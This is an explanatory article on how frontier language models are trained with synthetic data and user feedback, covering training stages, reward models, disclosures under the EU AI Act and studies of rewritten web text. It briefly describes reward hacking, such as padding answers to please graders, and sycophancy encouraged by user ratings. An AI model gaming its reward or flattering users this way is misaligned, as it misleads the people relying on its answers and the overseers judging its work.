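# Synthetic Data and User Feedback in the Training of Frontier AI Models

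## Synthetic data, user feedback and the stages of training

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model wrote, wholly or in part. User feedback is data from people's use of a finished model, such as thumbs-up ratings, edits, complaints and abandoned conversations. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on both. They also use two older kinds of data. Natural text is what people wrote for websites, books and each other, and annotator data is the answers and judgments of people whom a developer recruits to produce them under written guidelines. The phrase "human data" often covers natural text, annotator data and user feedback, even though they provide very different evidence about what a model ought to write.

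Training happens in stages, and each stage uses different data. A single user request can illustrate all the stages: "Write an email of under 100 words asking my landlord to return my deposit."

### Pre-training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer starts with an untrained network and has it predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a body of text, adjusting the network's parameters after each batch of predictions. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which labs filter from 10 to 20 times as much raw text.

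The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer it. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose base version correctly completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida. Given the deposit request, a base model might write the email, but it might also continue with a second request or a forum reply recommending small claims court, since all of these follow similar sentences somewhere on the web.

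Developers add synthetic text at this stage because the web has too little of what they want a model to learn. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, explains this reasoning in detail. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. The team wanted to shift the balance of the corpus towards chosen subjects and to add what people seldom write down, above all the steps by which they reach an answer. The synthetic text therefore includes worked reasoning for 250 million maths problems and 259 million programming tasks that a model made up. *It's All Training* (2026) criticises web crawls for the same gap and uses an entirely synthetic corpus, which models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.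 A developer who chooses the source articles has more control over content than anyone has over the web. To get better deposit emails, for example, a developer could have a model rewrite a dense page of tenancy law as a plain explanation, or as a tenant's question with an answer.

Models that write trillions of tokens repeat themselves, though, and the K2 Team treats this as its main constraint. It varies its prompts along many independent attributes, which gives about 66 billion combinations for programming tasks, and it grounds prompts in real web documents. Repetition is a worse problem when each new model trains on the last one's output, because quality or diversity can decline over generations. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

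More surprisingly, the team does not check most of its synthetic answers. It argues that a document is a long series of separate predictions, so a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound notation and technique, and discarding it would reduce variety. That seems right for scattered errors, but less convincing for a mistake that the generating model makes every time, because a model trained on many copies of it will learn it as thoroughly as a fact.

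Many coding models now go through an additional stage, mid-training, before post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes this stage as training on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of AI agents at work.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. The developer pairs the deposit request with a good email and adjusts the parameters to make each token of that email more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, the request normally does not count towards the training signal, so the model learns to write responses rather than requests.

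People wrote the roughly 10,000 example responses used to fine-tune InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for ChatGPT. Two years later, Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, more than paid writers could easily produce. Lambert describes the usual procedure. The developer takes a stock of good requests, often from people, and has a strong model vary them, so that a request for an email to a landlord might become one for an email to a gym that will not cancel a membership. A strong model then answers all the requests, and a filter removes the poor answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company uses both sources at this stage, fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".

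In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert judges that synthetic answers have "largely won" at this stage, because strong models now write better responses than most people can at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems, and elsewhere for work that models have not yet learned well, such as professional tasks in healthcare and law.

### Reward models

A model trained only on good emails gets no direct information about what makes an email bad. Preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better, provide that information. For example, an annotator might prefer a polite 80-word email that gives the address and a payment date to a 140-word email with the same content. A model will normally have written both emails, so even "human" preference data usually consists of human judgments about synthetic text.

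A reward model turns many such verdicts into a score. It is a language model with an altered final layer, so that it outputs a single number, *r*, for a request and a response. Developers train it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

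If email A scores 2 and email B scores 1, the probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the judge's actual choice. For scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Lowering the loss over many pairs raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected responses.

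The single number has to reflect tone, accuracy, length and the annotator's taste. The theory behind such scores also assumes that preferences are stable and consistent, but Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that real preferences change over time, depend on how someone frames the choice, and can even be circular. Almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices, because they are easy to collect and comparing two emails is much easier than writing a good one.

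### Reinforcement learning and DPO

In reinforcement learning the model practises. It receives the deposit request and produces an email, the reward model scores the email, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Each response, or each sequence of actions if the model is working as an agent, is a rollout. Rollouts are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that is in training. They are also synthetic data, since the model is generating its own training text. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

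$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the request, *y* the rollout, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term measures how far the model has moved away from that copy, and β sets the price of moving.

The brake is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A model trained against it for long enough can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. A familiar example is padding, which models learn because graders often like longer answers. Developers therefore combine several rewards. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for its models, and liked by users.

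Code can compute some rewards without a subjective judgment. It can count the words in the deposit email, run a program against a test suite, or compare a sum with the right answer. The tasks themselves can be synthetic, with a model inventing the problems and a program checking the solutions. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers trained separate versions in five areas, including search and tool use, and then merged them into one. Each version acted in a sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Such checks are easy to run, and their results are hard to dispute. But they are narrow. For example, an email can pass the word count and still be too curt to be useful.

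Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without fresh rollouts. It takes the model's own change in probabilities as the score for a response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

These scores go directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let β be 0.1, and suppose training has made the model 150 times more likely than its frozen copy to write email A and 150 times less likely to write email B. The gap in scores is then about 1, which gives the same 73% as before. (Small changes in token probabilities can produce such large multiples because the probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) According to Lambert, DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance of the full procedure, at a far lower cost. Rejection sampling is an even simpler method, in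 which the developer generates many emails, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and runs SFT on it.

### From annotators to AI judges

At first, people provided the feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of systems' play to train them on Atari games. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT, which used about 100,000 comparisons, made it standard in 2022.

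The same year, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, which produced examples for SFT. The model also chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, which produced preference pairs. Anthropic called this second part reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

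The idea spread once models became reliable enough to grade responses, which Lambert places between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference labels from an AI model, then led developers to train many open models with DPO. Much of the appeal was the price, since a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from an LLM judge, a language model that decides which response is better, costs less than a cent. Since late 2024, developers have also given judges rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model writes for each prompt. For the deposit email, these might include "names the sum owed" and "makes no threats". Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

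Human annotators still do some of the work. Leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still establish the correct answers for benchmarks. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives a rule of thumb: human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but more labels from a biased judge only reinforce its bias. Researchers have found, for example, that language models used as judges favour their own style.

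### What users leave behind

Users give explicit feedback when they answer a question in the interface. A thumbs-up on the deposit email is a single bit that records satisfaction with one answer at one moment, without a reason. A choice between two emails shown side by side yields a preference pair from the person who needed the email. Users can also give their reasons in a written comment, if they take the time to write one.

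Implicit feedback comes from what users do after a response. Someone who copies a drafted email and leaves was probably content, though people also leave when they give up. Someone who repeats the request was probably dissatisfied, and a follow-up such as "Make it firmer" also identifies the fault. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such follow-up messages into five types: praise, a rephrased request, notice of an error, notice of an error with a correction, and a request for missing information. Praise was rare, and users gave some of it to models that had just complied with a harmful request.

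Data on user behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a tool that comments on research papers and lets users click "resolve" to mark a comment as dealt with. Users resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so some were probably using the button to dismiss comments they disliked. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) uses clicks on links as its measure of success, partly because people who click are more likely to return than people who give a thumbs-up. Return visits are reasonable to care about, but they do not establish that a tool's report was accurate.

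### How users differ from annotators

Model developers buy annotators' judgments. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical small contract of about $500,000 over six weeks, with long instructions that settle edge cases and priorities. The data arrives weekly, and the buyer discards most of the early batches. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which outside annotators were paid for each accepted conversation and poor work could be rejected or sent back.

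Nobody recruits users in this way, so the people who rate a model are not a representative sample of its users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives this warning about ratings of Anthropic's Claude. About three-quarters of the ratings from October and November 2024 were positive, but they cover only the conversations that users chose to rate.

Users also give feedback without following guidelines. One may reject the deposit email for its tone and another because the landlord said no. Much of what they ask for is personal, as when a user requests a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort critical feedback from real conversations. The model classified only 48% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

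Users judge a response by what they can see. If an email written by the model cites a 14-day legal deadline that does not exist, it looks more authoritative and may earn a thumbs-up. An annotator instructed to check facts is more likely to catch the error. Users can also overlook problems in pleasant, agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

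Most users give no explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat, a coding assistant. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request and 4,773 in which they rephrased one. Developers therefore look for implicit signals, even though these are ambiguous.

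Users have real needs, an advantage that money cannot easily buy. A tenant who asks a model for help with a landlord has a real landlord to deal with, while an annotator has to imagine what the tenant wants. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from a workplace carry over to the people who eventually use the model.

### Where the two meet

User feedback mostly applies to text a model has already written, and developers can use it in four ways. They can score outputs by training a reward model on users' reactions to thousands of emails, then using it to grade rollouts that no user will see. They can select outputs by asking users to pick one email out of four and keeping the chosen ones as training examples. They can also use feedback to prompt a rewrite. If a user says "make it firmer", the model writes a firmer email, which becomes the new target for the original request. Finally,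 feedback can reveal a fault. If tenants keep complaining about invented deadlines, the developer can search the training data and the rewards for the cause.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down scoring needs many ratings, but one specific complaint can be enough to reveal a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to improve answers that real users had criticised. The larger model addressed the criticism in 70% of cases without seeing the user's message and in 89% when shown it. The smaller model's figures were 26% and 53%. An LLM judge scored the results, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real conversations. But the gain also appeared in a test where the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and there the judge agreed strongly with people.

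## What AI companies disclose about synthetic and user data

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all state in official documents that they train leading models on both synthetic data and data from users, but the documents do not give the amount of either.

Companies disclose much of this information because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes all the leading language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which the Commission meant as a "common minimal baseline". The obligation has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

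Companies were slow to comply. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards, the short documents that accompany a release. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also lists 46 models that the Lab believes need a summary and lack one, though it calls the list preliminary. One of the 46 appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google covers in a summary for a whole model family.

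The form has separate headings for user data and synthetic data. Under user data, providers answer yes or no on whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and, separately, with their other products. They must then describe the products. Under synthetic data, they say whether they used any, name the models that generated it if those are on the market, and describe any others.

### What the companies answered

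Anthropic answers Yes to all three questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions when users submit feedback (for example, through the thumbs buttons), report bugs or otherwise choose to share their data. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models. Anthropic is vaguer about synthetic data. When asked which models generated it, the company lists only types (speech-to-text models, language models and vision-language models) and adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

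OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on synthetic data and on user interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, but not on interactions with the model itself. The synthetic data came from models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models, some of them from other companies. OpenAI uses the specialised models where training data is scarce, for instance in particular languages or subjects.

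OpenAI's No probably means less than it seems to. OpenAI dated the summary 2 September 2026, a day before it put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market, so the model had no public users to learn from. Conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT would count under "other products". Anthropic also dated its summary at release but answered Yes, perhaps because it counts its employees' use of internal versions. The two companies' practices may be much the same. However, OpenAI says its disclosures also apply to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra. Those releases could be trained on data from the first one's users, and the No would rule that out if OpenAI means it literally.

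Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven models based on it. Google writes that it trains on data from users of its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", and that it used the publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. The synthetic data statement can hardly apply to the original training of Gemini 3 Pro, which was the first of the family to reach the market. It presumably applies to later models, but readers cannot tell which ones because a single document covers the whole family.

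Four weeks later, Google published a second summary, for Gemma 4, with the same title and almost identical wording. People can run Gemma on their own computers, where Google does not see their conversations. The only user data Google names is again chats with Gemini Apps, so people who use Gemini Apps are helping to train Gemma.

The form has no heading for annotator data, and companies report it in different places. OpenAI lists data from vendors and "experienced professionals" under other sources. Google mentions human-preference data in its general description of the training data, and data from its workforce under other sources. Anthropic includes preference data in its list of text types. User feedback has no heading either, so a Yes under user data could mean that a company trains a reward model on users' ratings, or that it reuses their requests as practice tasks and ignores their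 feedback on the answers.

### Model cards and system cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is as informative as the EU form. It lists data from users of Google's products, "user interactions with the model" and AI-generated synthetic data among the model's training data. Later cards can be less direct. The training data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card refers back to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an entry for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, but in early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab listed no EU summary for any Gemini 4 model.

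Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses synthetic data. It also refers to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", a phrase that covers both user data and annotator data without distinguishing them.

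Researchers have had little more success asking companies directly. For its *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked Google how it acquires its data. Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and gave some examples, and the Stanford team scored the answer 0.

### How the AI Accountability Lab graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab developed its grading system with a co-author from Mozilla. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the framework, and the Lab's *Methodology* page lists all 242 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 25. Criteria for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. Both scores are percentages of the points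 available. An A+ requires 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

The table shows the Lab's scores from its 2026 evaluations of *Claude Opus 5*, *Gemma 4* and *GPT-5.5*. The last two columns give the transparency score and the usefulness score, in that order.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | User data section | Synthetic and other data section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% (C) | 48.9% (D+) | 45.5% / 50.0% | 51.2% / 41.5% |
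| Gemma 4 | 59.5% (C) | 53.6% (C) | 45.5% / 50.0% | 78.2% / 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.6% (C+) | 47.5% (D+) | 74.1% / 50.0% | 92.7% / 70.7% |

By December, Gemma 4 had a C+ for transparency on the Lab's tracker. Gemini 3 Pro had the same grades as Gemma 4, and GPT-6 Astra had the same grades as GPT-5.5. Some smaller developers scored far higher. The French start-up Pleias, for example, earned an A+ on both scales for its Baguettotron and Monad models.

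Anthropic earned 25 of the 55 transparency points available in the user-data section for Claude Opus 5: 11 for filling in the basic answers, 11 for accuracy and 3 for consistency. It lost the other 30 on two criteria worth 15 points each, one for listing every product that supplied user data and one for listing only those products. OpenAI received half marks on both for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also scored higher in the synthetic-data section, because it named specific models that generated the data and Anthropic did not.

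The 11 points for accuracy deserve caution because the Lab cannot inspect the training data and assumes that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. The Lab also gives the most weight to criteria about the list of websites a company crawled, which matters most to copyright holders, while the yes-or-no answer on synthetic data earns a single point for completeness. The grades are therefore a good guide to how carefully a company filled in the form, but not to how much anyone can learn about its mix of data.

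### What users can keep out of training

Consumers can usually keep ordinary conversations out of training by changing a setting. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT and Codex interactions depends on users' privacy settings and opt-outs. Since changing its terms in August 2025, Anthropic has asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether their conversations can be used for training. Google refers to its terms of service and to user consent "where legally required", so the protection may depend on where a person lives.

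Opting out of training may not cover conversations that a user rates. Anthropic treats feedback given through the thumbs buttons as a route into training separate from a user's general choice to share data. OpenAI has similarly warned on its help pages that if someone who has opted out rates a response, it may still train on the whole conversation. A person who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about a medical problem may therefore also be sharing their description of the problem.

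Business customers have stronger data protections than consumers. Since 2023, OpenAI has said that it does not train by default on data from its business versions of ChatGPT or from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic left its commercial plans and API out of the 2025 change. Google's API terms have exempted only paid use. If the companies keep to these terms, the user data they train on comes disproportionately from consumers and contains less of the work that people do through an employer's account. That may be one reason OpenAI pays professionals to create examples of "real-world knowledge work".

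OpenAI says it also filters personal information from its training data, but it claims only to "reduce" the amount. Website owners can separately use a file called robots.txt to tell the companies' crawlers not to access their sites.

### Apple's private selection of synthetic messages

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, published in April 2025, describes a method Apple uses to learn from people's emails without collecting them, in order to improve features such as email summaries. A language model first writes a large set of synthetic messages on many topics. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents properties such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with embeddings of a few of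 its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match. Differential privacy, a technique based on random noise, lets Apple learn which synthetic messages were picked most often across all devices without learning which one any particular device picked. Apple can use those messages as training or test data, or create variations of them, such as by changing tennis to football in an invitation, and repeat the process.

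A simplified example shows why the noise does not ruin the result. Suppose there are 100 synthetic messages, and each device reports its true choice half the time and a random message otherwise. A message that 10% of devices really chose will appear in about 5.5% of reports, and one that no device chose will appear in about 0.5%. Any single report may be random, but the difference is clear across many thousands of devices. The method depends on the starting set, because a device has to pick the closest message even when none is close, though the later rounds help with this.

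### Ratios, weights and effects

The EU form has no field for the share of training data that was synthetic or came from users. Providers report only the total amount of each type of content, such as text or images, in one of three broad bands, and the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from the summaries, lists Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro in that band. The K2-Horizon models, with their trillions of synthetic tokens, would also be in it, but so could a model trained on no synthetic text. Providers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, which could exclude a constantly growing store of user chats.

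Companies can choose to publish how much of their training data is synthetic. In its 2024 technical report on Phi-4, a small language model, Microsoft stated that synthetic text made up 40% of the pre-training mixture and rewritten web text another 15%. Yet the AI Accountability Lab gives Phi-4's EU summary a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the worst pair of grades in its table.

Even exact ratios would not show how much influence each source has. If a developer doubles the weight of the reward for answers that users like, the model's behaviour can change considerably without any added data. OpenAI described some of its reward signals when it explained a failed update to GPT-4o, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described training on its live users. The EU form does not require such accounts.

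The two sources also mix across model generations. OpenAI collected user data to train GPT-5.5, then used GPT-5.5 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. Users' tastes can therefore influence the newer model through text that OpenAI correctly labels as synthetic. The Lab's criteria include links to the generating models' summaries, which would help readers trace this influence, but OpenAI provides no such links.

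Measuring how a data source affects a model requires training comparable versions with and without it. For the largest models, only the developers have the data and computing power to do this. Outside researchers make the comparison with smaller models, where they can hold the amount of training fixed and change only the text.

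## Rewritten web text in pre-training

Many of these comparisons use web pages that a model has rewritten. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) argues that rewriting is easier to scale than writing from nothing, which requires somebody to think of enough subjects to fill trillions of tokens. The web already covers those subjects, though often badly. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA, where Tramel works, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Tramel estimates that generating the synthetic tokens takes about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus.

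### How a page becomes training text

The developer starts with pages from a web crawl, often after simple rules have removed duplicates and very short pages. The developer then prompts a model to rewrite each page. The table shows what the model might produce from an invented page of advice for tenants.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | HOME > TIPS > Moving out?? Landlord has 30 days to give deposit back, can keep some for damage NOT normal wear. Must send list!! Share this |
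| Article | A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the tenant moving out. The landlord may deduct the cost of damage, but not of normal wear, and must send a list of deductions. |
| Questions and answers | How long does a landlord have to return a deposit? Thirty days. Can the landlord charge for normal wear? No, only for damage. |
| Textbook passage | A deposit protects a landlord against damage. Suppose a tenant pays $900 and leaves a broken window that costs $150 to replace. The landlord keeps $150 and returns $750. Exercise: what should the landlord return if the only fault is a faded carpet? |

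The article and the questions use only information from the page, but the textbook passage needs a sum of money and a broken window, which the model makes up.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested all three forms. For articles, they prompted a model to rewrite each page in Wikipedia-style English, keeping the same content at full length. For questions and answers, they prompted it to write pairs that cover the whole page. For textbooks, the model first turned the page into an outline of ten chapters, then wrote each chapter from the outline without the page, so most of the detail had to come from what the model learned in its own training.

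A model can introduce errors even when the source text is in its prompt. In one of the published samples, a model converted an advert for a Porsche intercooler into questions and answers. It wrote a question about the cooling area of the stock unit and gave the answer "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which describes the advertised part.

Kang and colleagues filtered their rewrites only by length, removing texts that were far too short or too long. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, were much stricter. They trained a small classifier to tell good documents from random rewrites and kept the top-scoring 10%, though this filter did not check facts either. Their examples of good documents were synthetic answers to instructions and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Reddit readers' votes therefore influenced which rewrites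 were kept, the closest any of these experiments came to using user feedback.

Finally, the researchers shuffle the surviving rewrites together with natural documents in a chosen proportion and train on the result.

### How much rewritten text is best

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote most of the synthetic text. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and was not filtered for quality. The researchers measured each model's validation loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen, on natural English from sources such as books, legal documents and medical papers. The table compares each mixture with natural text alone, for models with 1 billion parameters.

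| Synthetic text | Loss at 100% synthetic | Loss at 67% | Loss at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | About the same | Lower | Lower, similar to 67% |
| Questions and answers | About the same | Lower | Lower, similar to 67% |
| Textbooks | Clearly higher | Higher | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |

At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. A speed-up of that size can come from a small difference in loss, as the formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their results makes clear:

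$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and β are constants. The curve flattens as *D* grows. Suppose, hypothetically, that natural text brings a model to a loss of 2.2 after 200 billion tokens and 2.1 after 2 trillion. A mixture that reaches 2.1 after 200 billion tokens is then ten times faster, although its loss is less than 5% lower than that of natural text after the same number of tokens.

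The formula works well within the range of the experiments. Fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, it predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. But leading models have far more parameters and train on at least 50 times as much text. Kang and colleagues also projected how larger models would perform with training held at 50 billion tokens. In these projections, as model size increased, models trained only on rewrites fell behind those trained only on web text, and the 67% mixtures became slightly worse than the 33% ones.

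To find the best share, the team trained about 400 more models. For rewritten articles, the best share was around 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it started below 5% and rose with scale. The 30% figure has since become a popular rule of thumb, but the team tested no share between 20% and 50% in these runs, so the figure must rest on interpolation or on the earlier runs at 33%. A safer reading would be that the best share lies between 20% and 50%.

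Using a larger model to rewrite web text did not reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing up to 20% rewritten text. The 8-billion model's text was better training data than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's questions and answers were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its articles were worse.

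The rewritten text did not harm the models, although some theorists had predicted that even a small share of synthetic data would. The results for the synthetic textbooks were closer to that prediction. Both were tested in single rounds of training, so the results do not show whether model collapse would occur over several generations.

### Recycling the pages that filters reject

Filtering can leave a developer with so few good pages that it has to train on them several times. Nguyen and colleagues developed REWIRE to address this shortage. The method uses Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to rewrite every page as if it were a rough draft. The model identifies the page's purpose, plans how an expert would write it, and writes an improved version. About 82% of the rewrites kept after filtering came from pages that a standard quality filter would reject.

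The table shows the results as percentages. The first figure is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The second is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 0.

| Model size and training tokens | Best natural text | Rewrites only | Equal mix | Natural text from twice as many pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 28.8 billion tokens | 26.6 / 28.9 | 26.6 / 27.0 | 26.8 / 29.9 | 25.2 / 29.4 |
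| 3 billion, 55.9 billion tokens | 25.1 / 36.2 | 28.6 / 31.7 | 28.5 / 36.4 | 25.6 / 36.9 |
| 7 billion, 138 billion tokens | 32.6 / 42.0 | not tested | 44.7 / 44.5 | 35.6 / 42.5 |
| 7 billion, 276 billion tokens | 42.6 / 45.6 | not tested | 49.9 / 47.9 | 47.2 / 47.4 |

On the 22-task average, rewrites alone scored below the best natural text at both model sizes where the team tried them, and the mix of the two beat either one alone. The largest gain on MMLU was 12.1 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model, and it shrank to 7.3 points with twice as much training. The smaller models' MMLU scores are too close to random guessing to mean much. The proportions also mattered. At 3 billion parameters, the equal mix added 0.2 points to the average, while a mix with 40% rewritten text added 1.3.

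Part of the gain might come from less repetition. In the shorter 7-billion run, the model trained on natural text saw each document about four times, while the model trained on the mix saw each about twice. The last column is a good check on this because it shows results with twice as much natural text instead. The mix still scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU and 2.0 higher on the average. In the longer run, though, its lead shrank to 2.7 and 0.5 points, so a developer could probably have gotten most of the benefit there by finding more good pages.

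Another likely source of the gain is what Llama learned in its training. One of the published samples was originally a page of nonsense stuffed with the search phrase "insert excel into onenote", and Llama rewrote it as a clear guide with three methods. Almost everything useful in the guide came from Llama. The mix may therefore raise MMLU scores partly because a small model is learning from one ten times its size. This is a good way to improve a small model, but it offers less to a developer whose model is already among the best.

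Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a generator that adds knowledge can also add errors. They tested their 7-billion-parameter models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the mix raised the score on one version from 23.4% to 26.6%. The gain is reassuring about popular myths, but it does not show that the rewrites are accurate.

REWIRE also requires a lot of compute. Generating 100 billion tokens takes about 88,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the filter then discards nine-tenths of the documents.

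### What natural text still provides

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (April 2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared prompts, generators and source pages under the same conditions. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half natural, and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The natural text consisted of pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value.

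The format of the rewrite made a large difference. Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.1, below the 13.8 of DCLM, the best purely natural corpus in the study. Four formats with more structure beat DCLM: maths problems with worked solutions, tables with a question, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), and tutorials. Each pair of scores in the next table gives the result for the half-natural, half-synthetic mix first, then for synthetic text alone.

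| Format | Average | HellaSwag | PIQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.3 → 15.2 | 7.7 → 7.0 | 6.1 → 5.8 | 53.8 → 54.1 |
| Tables | 14.8 → 13.7 | 7.4 → 6.1 | 5.9 → 5.0 | 47.4 → 46.6 |
| FAQs | 14.5 → 13.1 | 7.7 → 6.6 | 6.1 → 5.6 | 50.2 → 41.0 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 → 12.3 | 7.7 → 6.4 | 6.1 → 5.7 | 45.5 → 33.9 |
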